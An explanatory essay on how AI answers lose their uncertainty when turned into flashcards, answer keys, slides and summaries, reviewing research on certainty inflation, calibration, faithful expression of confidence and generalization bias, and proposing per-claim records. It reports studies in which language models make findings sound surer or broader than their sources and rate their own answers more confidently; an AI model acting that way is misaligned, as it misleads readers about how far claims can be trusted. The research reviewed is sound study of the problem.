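# Keeping uncertainty intact when AI answers are turned into flashcards, answer keys, slides and summaries

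## What is lost when an AI answer becomes a card, a key, a slide or a summary

People often convert answers from AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude into flashcards, quiz answer keys, slides, summaries or database fields. Each of these is a *derivative artifact*, the product of converting an earlier answer or text into another form. A long answer has room to mark some claims as firm, others as likely and others as unknown, but a flashcard has room for only a question and a few words, so claims that differ in certainty tend to look alike. This problem predates AI chatbots. *A Scalable and Adaptive Method for Finding Semantically Equivalent Cue Words* (2017), a paper on the vocabulary of scientific doubt, cites a 2001 finding by Horn that scientists who paraphrase cautious claims from the literature often leave the caution out.

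In an invented example, someone asks an AI model about a migraine medicine, "drug X". The answer makes five claims, most with a percentage for how sure the model is. The right-hand columns show the one-line form each claim tends to take.

| Claim in the answer | Flashcard | Answer-key entry | Slide bullet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Regulators licensed it in 2019 (99%) | Year of licence? 2019 | 2019 | Licensed 2019 |
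| B. It cuts migraine by about two days a month, in adults, in two trials (95%) | Effect? Two fewer migraine days a month | Cuts migraine by 2 days a month | 2 fewer migraine days a month |
| C. It probably works by blocking receptor R (70%) | Mechanism? Blocks receptor R | Blocks receptor R | Blocks receptor R |
| D. It may raise blood pressure (40%) | Side effect? Raises blood pressure | Raises blood pressure | Raises blood pressure |
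| E. Its safety in pregnancy is unknown | Safe in pregnancy? No | Not safe | (no bullet) |

Suppose the percentages are sound, so that claims at 70% turn out true seven times in ten. The four cards for A to D then contain, on average, 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.60 = 0.96 false answers, so a student who learns all four learns about one falsehood. A reader of the original answer faces the same expected number of errors but knows to check C and D first, since they account for 0.90 of the 0.96. The student loses that information even if nobody has added a false fact to the deck. The card for E also changes the claim itself, from "nobody knows whether it is safe" to "it is not safe".

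The left-hand column also contains most of a *claim record*, a list of each claim with its confidence, kind of doubt and source, made before converting the answer.

### The kinds of uncertainty signal

An *uncertainty signal* is any part of a text that helps a reader tell how far to trust a claim. The most familiar is the *hedge*, a word or phrase that weakens commitment to a claim, such as "probably" in claim C. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023), a study of how language models respond to such wording, separates out "plausibility shields" like "I think", which lower the speaker's own commitment. It also describes strengtheners, which either assert certainty outright or, like the verb "know", presuppose that what follows is true. A rewrite can therefore raise certainty by adding a strengthener as well as by cutting a hedge. If "the trial suggests" becomes "researchers discovered", readers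 can't tell from the new wording that the original was hedged.

Claim D also has a hedge, "may", but its stated probability of 40% is more useful, because "may" alone could mean anything from a remote chance to a better-than-even one.

Claim B has a *scope limit*, "in adults", which states where the claim holds. Without it, the sentence has just as many hedges but also covers children. B also has a *source attribution*, "in two trials". Attributions can strengthen or weaken a claim, as *Navigating the Grey Area* points out. Two trials provide some evidence, but far from enough to settle the question. This is a different kind of doubt from the one "about two days" conveys. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, distinguish direct uncertainty, which concerns the fact or number itself, from indirect uncertainty, which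 concerns the quality of the evidence for it. A slide could give a careful range for the effect and still leave out that only two trials support it.

Claim E is a *statement that something is unknown*. It contains no hedge, and the model may be quite sure of it. Anyone who looks for caution by searching for cautious words can easily miss statements like this. *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (2021) compared the number of hedges in scientific sentences with the certainty those sentences expressed and found a correlation of only 0.55. One of its examples, "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship", expresses a great deal of doubt without using a hedge.

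The remaining claim, A, has only its "99%". Its plain wording is informative only by contrast with the claims around it. Once every card is worded just as plainly, the student has no more reason to trust the licensing date than the blood-pressure warning.

*Expressed certainty* is how sure a text sounds about a claim, whatever its writer believes. *Certainty inflation* occurs when a conversion makes a claim sound surer than it did in the source. *Over-hedging* is the opposite fault, adding doubt that the source or the evidence does not support, such as putting "possibly" in front of 2019 in a deck.

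### Belief, answer and artifact

A card can mislead because the model was wrong about the world, because the answer misstated the model's confidence, or because the conversion changed the answer. People call all three "overconfidence", but they are separate problems and are measured separately.

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often the claims turn out true. Applying it to a model requires an estimate of the model's *internal confidence*, meaning how likely its own computations make an answer. ("Belief" is shorthand for that figure and implies nothing about a mind.) A common way to estimate it is to ask the same question repeatedly. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, drew 20 further answers to each question and took the share that did not contradict the original. If 14 of 20 new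 answers are compatible with "it blocks receptor R", the model's internal confidence in that claim is 0.7. The model is calibrated at that level if about seven in ten such claims are true.

Calibration is a property of groups of claims and gives little information about any one of them. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, describe an extreme case. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores cannot separate right answers from wrong ones.

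*Faithful expression* is the match between internal confidence and the wording of the first answer. The 2024 paper by Yona and colleagues scores it claim by claim. Each claim gets a "decisiveness", the probability that a reader would give it on the strength of the wording alone, and the score for an answer with n claims is

faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) × Σ |decisiveness − internal confidence|.

Suppose the model had written claims A to D as flat facts, each with a decisiveness of 1. The differences would be 0.01, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.60, which average 0.24 and give a score of 0.76. That score looks respectable even though the answer presents a 40% claim as settled, so the average needs to be read together with the worst single claim.

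*Preservation* is the match between the certainty expressed in an AI answer and the certainty expressed in the card, key, slide or summary made from it. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculate the difference by subtracting the original text's certainty from the rewritten text's, so a positive value means that certainty was inflated. The calculation doesn't include whether the claim is true or how confident the model is in it.

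Each gap can open while the other two stay shut, as claim C shows:

| What fails | How often such claims are true | Internal confidence | First answer | Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration only | 30% | 70% | "probably blocks R" | "probably blocks R" |
| Faithful expression only | 70% | 70% | "blocks R" | "blocks R" |
| Preservation only | 70% | 70% | "probably blocks R" | "blocks R" |

The last two rows end in the same card, so nobody can tell from the card alone whether the answer or the conversion was at fault. If the answer was at fault, the model has to word its answers better. If the conversion was, the converter has to stop deleting words.

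A perfect score on calibration need not make faithful expression any more likely, or vice versa. There is some evidence for this, and the 2024 paper supports it with a thought experiment. A model trained on conspiracy forums may be internally very confident of a falsehood. If it hedged to match the real odds, it would misreport its own confidence, while a faithful answer would state the falsehood firmly. In the 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes", which only better knowledge can fix.

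*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on ten datasets. For one of them, Tulu 3 8B, faithfulness across datasets had a correlation of 0.61 with the Brier score, the average squared error between confidence and correctness. Higher Brier scores are worse, so this model tended to word its confidence more faithfully on datasets where that confidence matched the facts less well. For other models the correlation was close to zero. *MetaFaith* also tested three established calibration methods on four models. Temperature scaling, which rescales a model's probabilities, changed faithfulness only slightly, more often raising it than lowering it. The other two methods cut it from between 0.51 and 0.62 to between 0.10 and 0.29, on a scale where a model that always answers decisively gets about 0.5. One of those two changes how confidence is estimated, so part of its drop may reflect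 the change in measurement rather than worse wording. Even allowing for that, nothing in the results suggests that better calibration leads to more faithful wording.

Newer models still do not reliably match their wording to their internal confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models use hedges such as "perhaps" consistently, even if they use them differently from people. For each of 13 models, they averaged the internal confidence behind each hedge and checked whether that average held for other questions. For GPT-5, it was off by 0.11 on fresh questions from the same dataset and by 0.26 on other datasets. Gemini 3.1 Pro had smaller errors, 0.08 and 0.12, but its ranking of hedges by confidence carried over poorly from one dataset to the next. Converting a model's "probably" into a data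 field reading "70%" therefore adds precision that the word did not have.

How well a model preserves a claim's uncertainty seems just as unrelated to whether it internally supports the claim. Belem and colleagues tested whether models inflate claims they support and tone down those they oppose, and found no meaningful correlation (about −0.1) on a set of scientific findings. On this evidence, a model with excellent knowledge and excellent judgement of its own limits could still make bad flashcards.

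Errors at different stages can also cancel out. If the answer hedges a claim too much ("I think it was 2019") and the card drops the hedge, the card is closer to the truth than the answer was, but a strict test of preservation will still count the change as inflated confidence. Preserving the level of confidence in the original answer is useful to the extent that it was justified.

### How a signal disappears

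In the simplest kind of loss, the claim stays but its hedge, scope limit or source is deleted. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) examines this in hospital notes, where "possible pneumonia" becomes "pneumonia". The change matters because a possible diagnosis may call for another scan, while a definite one may lead straight to treatment. Without instructions to preserve uncertainty, the tested models dropped the hedge from about two in five of the findings they kept. Belem and colleagues give an example from radiology, in which a report offered chronic lung disease as one possible explanation, among others, for extra space behind the breastbone, and the paraphrase attributed the space to lung disease. The cards for C and D lose information in the same way.

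The uncertain claim can also be dropped entirely. Du and colleagues measure this separately, checking first whether a finding appears in the new text and then whether its level of uncertainty survived. Because the second score covers only the findings that remain, a converter that dropped every doubtful finding would do very well on it. Omitting claim C might be prudent, since a student loses little by not learning a mechanism that is only 70% likely. Omitting D removes a safety warning. Omitting E is worse, because an audience that sees a slide listing a drug's benefits with no line on pregnancy may assume there is nothing to worry about. *Abstention* means leaving an item unanswered because the model cannot support an answer. Unlike an omission, it leaves a blank that the reader can see.

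In the remaining case, the model writes in the chat that C and D are tentative and that E has no answer yet, but leaves these caveats off the cards. The person who asked has both texts and is not misled. When that person sends the deck to a class, the students get only the cards.

Summaries written without AI can lose uncertainty too. Van der Bles and colleagues give the example of the British government's September 2002 dossier on Iraqi weapons. The Butler Review, the later official inquiry, found no deliberate distortion, but it found that the non-public intelligence assessments had contained expressions of uncertainty that the dossier left out or did not make clear enough. The public could not check the dossier against the assessments, as officials with access to them could have.

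Chat products now make the same separation routine. Anthropic, which makes Claude, uses "artifact" more narrowly, for a document, small app or similar item that a user creates with the model. In 2025 it told users that publishing an artifact kept the surrounding conversation private. Under the later rules in its *Share artifacts*, anyone with the link can open an artifact published from a chat, without an account, and the owner can embed it in another website. Sharing the conversation requires a separate public link. There are good privacy reasons for this, but people who see only the artifact miss any caveats the model gave in the conversation.

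When a caveat stays behind in the chat, the loss is hardest to repair for someone who sees only the finished deck. The person who held the conversation can scroll up, or may remember that the blood-pressure claim was shaky, but a student with the deck has no record to consult and no hint that one exists. Du and colleagues make a similar point about patients, who usually cannot assess the underlying evidence and may take a definite-sounding statement at face value. The fault is also easy to miss in testing, because an evaluator who reads the whole chat will find the caveat there and pass the answer. The eventual reader may also be another AI component. In a *handoff*, one component passes a result to another that will act on it, and the receiving component may get only a field that reads "side effect: raises blood pressure".

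## How often rewriting makes claims sound surer than their source

A converter that turns "probably blocks receptor R" into "blocks receptor R" has clearly made the claim sound surer. Many changes are harder to judge. Two readers might disagree, for example, about whether "our findings demonstrate" sounds surer than "we show". Belem and colleagues had to settle cases like this before they could count how often language models change the certainty of a text while rewording it.

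### Measuring the change

*Certainty distortion* is the share of rewritten texts that sound either more or less certain than the original, whether the shift is slight or drastic. If 27 paraphrases in 100 sound surer and 24 sound less sure, distortion is 51%.

Earlier researchers' classifiers, which scored one text at a time, did badly at this because they gave nearly every text a high score. Belem and colleagues instead showed both texts to GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, without saying which was the original. They asked it which text communicated its main finding more confidently, on a five-point scale from "clearly A" to "clearly B". The model answered twice, with the order of the texts reversed the second time. If it favoured the same text both times, the milder of the two answers counted. If its two answers conflicted, the pair counted as a tie.

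To check this judge, 129 American adults with degrees compared texts from a pool of 240 pairs. They agreed with one another only weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The judge's answers had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the average human rating, compared with 0.34 for a typical person. The judge can therefore substitute for a reader about as well as another reader could, though any one reader may not notice a shift that the judge records. The pairs were all scientific findings, so the judge's radiology results have had no similar check.

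The judge also reports some changes in certainty that did not occur. In an early trial with a simpler three-way choice, it detected 99 of 100 deliberate reductions in certainty and 91 of 100 deliberate increases, but it also reported a change in 13 of 100 pairs that Belem and colleagues had designed to be equally certain. If the final version of the judge makes similar errors, it would report some distortion even for a flawless rewriter.

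### Scientific findings and radiology reports

The main experiment used 397 sentences from scientific papers and 800 from chest X-ray reports, half of which the researchers picked for their uncertain wording. Five models, most of them small, paraphrased every sentence. They also rewrote each scientific finding as a *New York Times* journalist might and simplified each radiology sentence for a patient. The table gives the percentage of rewrites whose certainty changed, then the number of inflated rewrites for each deflated one.

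| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, simplified | Inflated per deflated, science | Inflated per deflated, radiology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
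| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Averaged over the four tasks, distortion rates ranged from 30% for GPT-5.4 nano to 49% for Llama. Models usually strengthened claims one and a half to two times as often as they weakened them. The exceptions were on science, where GPT-5.4 nano and Llama did both about equally often, and on radiology, where Llama weakened more claims than it strengthened.

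If most of the originals were hedged, models would strengthen claims somewhat more often than they weakened them, because a very tentative sentence can hardly become more tentative. Belem and colleagues therefore compared the least certain quarter of the scientific findings with the most certain quarter. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano made 50% to 75% of the tentative findings sound more certain, while the models made only 20% to 50% of the confident findings sound less certain. Claude and Gemini also strengthened about a fifth of the already confident findings, in one case changing "We show" to "Our analysis proves".

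The measured rate of distortion depends heavily on how large a change must be to count. In news rewriting, the rate falls from 44–75% to 4–16% if only "clearly" different pairs count, though four of the five models still made more clear increases in certainty than clear decreases. An older classifier, used as a second judge, put distortion at 29–42% in news rewriting and 6–13% in radiology paraphrasing. The tendency to inflate certainty is therefore better established than any single percentage, and the 75% figure includes many shifts that a reader might consider unimportant.

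### Repeated rewriting, larger models and whole documents

Text is often converted more than once, as when an answer becomes a summary and the summary becomes a slide. Belem and colleagues simulated this by having each model paraphrase its own output five times and comparing every version with the original. For scientific findings, nearly all the change came in the first paraphrase. For radiology sentences, the change kept growing in later ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the radiology sentences sound more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five, while the share it made less certain stayed flat. One sentence began as "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs), then said that they "may be present", and ended with "are present".

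The radiology sentences contained about three times as many hedges per hundred words as the scientific ones, so they had more to lose, though this may not fully explain the difference. Each step in the effusion example looks harmless compared with the one before it. A person or an AI agent that checks each version only against the previous one could approve every step and still end up with a diagnosis the radiologist never made.

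Larger models did not reliably do better. On news rewriting, distortion fell from 75% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.7, and from 75% to 70% between two Gemini models. GPT-5.4, at 46%, was no better than the smallest model in its family, but it erred in the other direction, inflating 15% of the findings and deflating 31%. On radiology paraphrases, size made no consistent difference. The leading models of December 2026 are newer than all of these, and results this uneven are a poor guide to how they would score.

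With whole documents, the judge first had to match each claim in the rewrite to its counterpart in the source. In 500 academic abstracts, 15% to 25% of the matched claims changed in certainty, and increases outnumbered decreases by at least three to one for every model. The rate of change was only 2% to 5% for full radiology findings. Belem and colleagues call these results initial evidence because they have not validated the matching method against human readers. The results also exclude claims that the rewrite dropped.

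### Asking the model to keep the certainty

Explicit instructions reduced the distortion but did not eliminate it. Belem and colleagues added three instructions to the science prompts, one after another: to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate, and to "preserve the degree of certainty in the original text". With all three, average distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news.

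The first two instructions reduced inflation and deflation alike. Only the third, which mentions certainty, stopped inflation from being more common than deflation. For paraphrases, the full set of instructions brought inflation down from 26.7% to 19.4% and deflation from 23.9% to 20.7%. These rates are almost equal, so the average paraphrase was about as certain as its source, but two in five still differed from their source in certainty.

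Overstated and understated claims can cancel out in an average, even though each one is wrong. Suppose a source says that drug X may block receptor R and that regulators licensed it in 2019. If one flashcard says the drug blocks the receptor and another says regulators "reportedly" licensed it, both cards misstate the source. A general instruction can make a model's wording more cautious overall, but keeping each claim at its original level of certainty requires comparing it with the source, which the instruction doesn't guarantee. Belem and colleagues therefore suggest checking individual rewrites against their sources and rejecting those whose certainty has changed.

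### Summaries that widen the claim

A rewrite can also broaden a claim without changing its hedges, for instance by dropping the limit "in adults". Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, studied this kind of change in 4,900 summaries by ten models. The models summarized 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals.

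They looked for three signs that a conclusion had broadened. The first was a switch from a quantified or limited statement to a *generic*, which describes a whole category without "some" or "most", such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". The second was a switch from past to present tense, such as from "was effective" to "is effective". The third was a recommendation where the original only described a result. In one example, the abstract reported that dulaglutide, at two specified weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

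The highest rates came from summaries of 100 medical abstracts. Twenty of the abstracts already contained a broad conclusion, leaving 80 that a summary could broaden. This table shows how many of those 80 each model broadened, first when simply asked for a summary and then when also told not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71 | 73 |
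| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 61 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 8 |

The study's headline figure of 73% comes from Llama, which dropped restrictions from 73 of all 100 abstracts. Among only the abstracts that contained a restriction, the rate is 91%. Changes in the opposite direction were rare, at no more than 7 in 100 for any of the newer models.

Asking for accuracy led to more broad conclusions from every model tested except Claude, and nearly doubled the odds of one across the whole study. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have caused this, much as being told not to think of a pink elephant makes people think of one, but they have not tested this. The word "inaccuracies" may instead be too vague, since a model could get every drug name and number right while dropping "in this trial". That would fit Belem and colleagues' finding that their prompt corrected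 the lean only once it mentioned certainty, although the two teams used different models and measures.

Two other recommendations from this study conflict with Belem and colleagues' findings. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarizing science because its summaries stayed closest to the originals, but Claude Haiku 4.5 was close to the worst in Belem and colleagues' news task. Peters and Chin-Yee also recommend a low *temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, because a temperature of zero cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. Belem and colleagues found that the same setting increased distortion for every model, by 9% to 20%. Scope and certainty may respond differently, or the models may differ. Neither the choice of model nor a low temperature can replace checking the output.

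### When a broader statement is an overstatement

Peters and Chin-Yee compared each summary with the text it summarized and deliberately did not assess whether the broader conclusion was justified. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, a critical blog post, Grawitch argues that this limits what the results can show. Abstracts, especially in elite medical journals, are among the most cautious parts of a paper. The discussion section often generalizes further, and readers expect a summary to do some interpreting. On this view, the study shows that models depart from an abstract's wording, but not whether they are exaggerating or drawing a reasonable inference.

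The study's own data give this objection some support. Only 20 of the medical abstracts had broad conclusions, but 88 of the 100 from general science journals did, which suggests that house style affects the count considerably. The objection has more force against some uses of the figures than others. If someone asks what a trial means for patients, a sensible generalization may be the best answer. If someone asks only for a summary of the text and the model adds a generalization, the reader can't tell it from the authors' own. The 73% is evidence about how well summaries preserve the source's claims, not the share of summaries that are false.

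Grawitch also ran the study's three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's own article, using ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did not reliably see the same generalizations. The test covered only one article, and Grawitch presents it as an anecdote, but it suggests that the 2025 rates may be out of date.

A generic isn't always an overstatement, because it can be logically true despite exceptions. Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues point this out in *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization*. Birds can fly, even though penguins can't. Likewise, "Statins reduce cardiovascular events" does not promise that every patient will benefit. A flashcard, though, has to be judged by how people read it.

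Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, tested whether generics make findings sound broader. They asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees to read 18 research conclusions, some written as generics, some in the past tense, and some with "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated how widely each conclusion applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". Generics sounded only modestly broader, with past-tense versions scoring 0.36 points lower and hedged versions 0.30 lower. Readers found the past-tense versions very slightly more credible than the generics.

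The reader's background made a comparable difference. Psychologists rated the generics 0.32 points lower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 points lower. A scientist may write a generic for colleagues who will read it narrowly, but a student who sees the same sentence on a flashcard may take it to cover nearly everyone. Comparing the card with its source cannot catch this problem, because the wording is identical.

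### How people compare

Human writers inflate findings too. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, the press release for Peters and Chin-Yee's study, stated that chatbots "produce inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. The researchers had measured how broad the conclusions were and not assessed their accuracy.

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the research papers behind them and any news stories that followed. For correlational studies, 33% of press releases and 39% of news stories made a stronger causal claim than the paper did. For studies of animals, cells or simulations, 36% of releases and 47% of news stories went further than the paper in drawing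 conclusions about humans. Where the question of advice arose, 40% of releases and 36% of news stories gave more direct advice than the paper did.

Much of the exaggeration in the news was already in the press release. When a release overstated a causal claim, 81% of the stories about it did too, compared with 18% when the release had been faithful. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the work on releases from 2014 and 2015. They found stronger causal claims than the paper's in 27% of releases and 49% of news stories. Their results for advice were less consistent, and they doubt that this category is a good measure of exaggeration. For example, a journalist who reports a health benefit of chocolate and adds a warning against overeating it has gone beyond the paper, but hardly exaggerated.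 Writing for a different audience can justify changing the wording, which is close to Grawitch's point about summaries.

The papers themselves sometimes overstate their evidence, and a faithful summary would repeat the overstatement. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) found that about 40% of 168 papers based on correlational evidence made causal claims. *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news* cites a finding that 34% of the 50 health studies shared most online overstated their evidence of a causal relation, as did 48% of the media articles about them.

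The 2020 paper also reports that causal overstatement in press releases fell from 28% in early 2014 to 13% in early 2015, just after Sumner and colleagues had publicized the problem. These figures exclude press releases on papers that had already overstated their results. Bratton and colleagues caution that the drop may be due to chance or to something other than the publicity.

These rates can't be ranked against the model results because the studies count different things. Peters and Chin-Yee offer a closer comparison. Expert summaries of their 100 medical articles, taken from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for clinicians, were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the expert summaries. But the experts were specialists writing for specialists, and they have less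 reason to hype a result than a university press office does. The comparison also left out Claude, the most restrained model in the tests on abstracts.

Belem and colleagues applied their own judge to the human-written news sentences paired with the scientific findings in their study, and measured distortion of 23.9%, compared with 44% to 75% for the models. They warn that this is not a controlled comparison, since the journalists had other aims and may have known more than the single sentence the models saw. The researchers also kept only pairs that human raters had scored as closely matching in content, which could have removed some of the journalists' worst exaggerations. The result makes it harder to argue that models merely reproduce the average habits of science news, but it does not establish that a journalist given the same sentence and request would do better.

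### What might cause it

Shortening a sentence tends to remove its hedges, which partly explains why rewrites sound surer than their source. Belem and colleagues found that shorter rewrites were more likely to inflate certainty. But news rewriting still raised certainty after they allowed for length, and several models inflated about half of the news sentences even when the rewrite was within one word of the original's length. Shortening probably matters more for flashcards and slides, which often cut a sentence down to a few words, than for these rewrites, which turned one sentence into another.

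When asked for journalism, models imitate journalists. Where one source sentence began "These studies provide evidence that", Claude and Gemini both wrote that scientists or researchers "have discovered" the result. GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept phrases such as "We find", and it had the lowest distortion in the news task. Genre can't explain everything, because plain paraphrasing, with no change of genre, altered the certainty of at least 37% of scientific findings. In Utrecht University's press release, Chin-Yee proposes more broadly that models generalize because they picked up the habit from scientific texts in their training data. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why summaries so often went further than the texts they summarized.

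Belem and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between a model's support for a claim and whether it made the claim sound more or less certain. They suspect that familiarity has some influence. A general scientific claim may resemble sentences from training that the model can draw on, whereas a finding about one patient's lungs is new to it. This could explain the lower rates in radiology, but they have not tested it.

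After learning to predict text, chat models are trained further on human preferences, a stage of post-training. There is evidence that this training penalizes hedging when models answer questions, and it could have the same effect when they rewrite text. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues found one sign that it might when they asked people and models how best to report a statistically significant finding with a medium effect. Only 6% of people chose the bare generic, "XYZ is an effective treatment", while 64% preferred "This study suggests". ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, on one occasion explaining that hedging "can dilute the message". The task involved no shortening, so at least this model seems to favour confident wording for its own sake. DeepSeek, which was also trained on human preferences, mostly chose "This study suggests", so such training need not produce the preference.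 Neither Belem and colleagues nor Peters and Chin-Yee tested this directly by giving one model the same rewriting tasks before and after preference training.

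## Recording each claim and its uncertainty before converting

A converter that is told to preserve certainty still has to work out how certain each claim was while it shortens the text. Making a claim record first separates the two tasks and lets a reviewer compare the finished artifact with the record line by line. Belem and colleagues did not test such a record, so the case for it rests on research on its parts.

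### Splitting the answer into claims

*CREDENCE* (2026), which describes a system for splitting sentences into claims, requires each claim to contain at most one separately verifiable assertion. It also requires that the claims together cover the whole sentence and mention everything it names, and that no two be near-paraphrases.

None of these requirements covers hedges or scope limits, and a claim record needs both. A program told to produce separate factual statements might turn "it probably works by blocking receptor R" into "drug X blocks receptor R", which overstates the claim before conversion begins. Splitting a claim too finely can also separate a finding from its scope limit. If claim B becomes "drug X cuts migraine by two days a month" and "the trials enrolled adults", a card made from the first sentence alone will leave out the limit to adults.

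Language models otherwise split text well. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a check by two of its authors of 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 long answers. Only one claim misstated the answer. Another 13 made no sense without the surrounding text, as "It may raise blood pressure" would on a card that never names the drug. The check covered factual errors and missing claims, so it doesn't show that hedges survive the splitting. Long answers may need two passes, as in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025), because the first pass can leave several claims joined together.

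Some claims depend on others. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, tells its authors to judge a conditional finding separately from the finding it depends on (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010, *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*). Suppose the answer had added that drug X is unsafe with a certain antidepressant because both act on receptor R. If that warning is 90% likely given claim C, and has no other support, its overall probability is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. Recording it at 90% would hide the uncertainty in claim C.

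### Naming the doubt and the source

A percentage doesn't tell the reader what to do about the doubt. The 70% for claim C could mean that the laboratory evidence is thin, that researchers disagree, or that the model has only a shaky recall of a settled fact. Looking the fact up would cure shaky recall, but would only confirm a real dispute. Suppose the model, when asked for its reasons, answers that researchers disagree about the mechanism and that the blood-pressure warning comes from a few case reports. The record then looks like this:

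| Claim, worded to stand alone | Confidence | Kind of doubt | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Regulators licensed drug X in 2019 | 99% (stated) | The model's recall of a date | None given; check the regulator's register |
| B. In adults, drug X cuts migraine by about two days a month | 95% (stated) | Limited scope; only two trials | Two trials, not named |
| C. Drug X probably works by blocking receptor R | 70% (stated) | Disputed | None given |
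| D. Drug X may raise blood pressure | 40% (stated) | Weak evidence | A few case reports, not named |
| E. Nobody knows whether drug X is safe in pregnancy | No figure for safety | Unknown; possibly out of date | None given; search for newer studies |

Entering 50% for claim E would suggest that evidence for and against safety is evenly balanced, when there is no evidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues' guidance forbids the equivalent mistake in words, which is using "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. Any confidence figure for E applies to the statement that nobody knows, and that statement could become false as soon as someone publishes a study.

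The guidance also separates the probability of an outcome from confidence in a finding. Authors judge confidence from the evidence ("limited", "medium" or "robust") and from how far experts agree ("low", "medium" or "high"), and they must leave a "traceable account" of how they reached it. The last two columns of the record hold similar information in plainer terms, which may be an advantage. Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both?* notes criticism that IPCC authors applied the framework inconsistently and that the distinctions between its scales remain unclear.

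### Where the confidence can come from

The easiest source of information about a claim's uncertainty is the hedging already in the text. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) describes a small model that converts a hedged sentence into a number, running on an ordinary computer at almost no cost. The number measures how sure the sentence sounds, which is the right thing to compare when checking whether a conversion kept the uncertainty, but it is little evidence of whether the claim is true.

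Another option is to send one more message asking the model for the probability that each claim is correct. However, models can give higher figures when the claims appear as their own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open-weight models the same answers to multiple-choice questions, either as the model's own reply or as text from the user. On average, the models were 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in the answers presented as their own, depending on how the researchers asked. When asked for a percentage, Llama 3.1 70B rated its "own" answers only 1.5 points higher, while Qwen3 30B rated them 35 points higher. A simple precaution is to paste the claims into a new conversation as the user's text and ask for probabilities there.

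Repeated sampling avoids asking the model to judge itself. Suppose someone asks "How does drug X work?" in ten new conversations. Six answers name receptor R, three name a different receptor, and one is too vague to count either way. Under the scoring that Liu and Cohan use, a contradiction counts as 1, an unclear case as 0.5 and agreement as 0, so the confidence in claim C is

1 − (3 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.65.

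Ten samples give only a rough estimate. If the samples are independent, the standard error here is about 0.15, so the result can't distinguish a 70% claim from a 55% one. Twenty samples reduce the error to about 0.11.

Sampling also misses errors that the model makes every time. If all ten answers named the same wrong receptor, the score would be a perfect 1. Training a model to judge itself may not solve this problem. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten models to predict whether they would answer factual questions correctly. The predictions tracked the models' accuracy on questions like those in training, but on other subjects they tracked how consistent the models' answers were.

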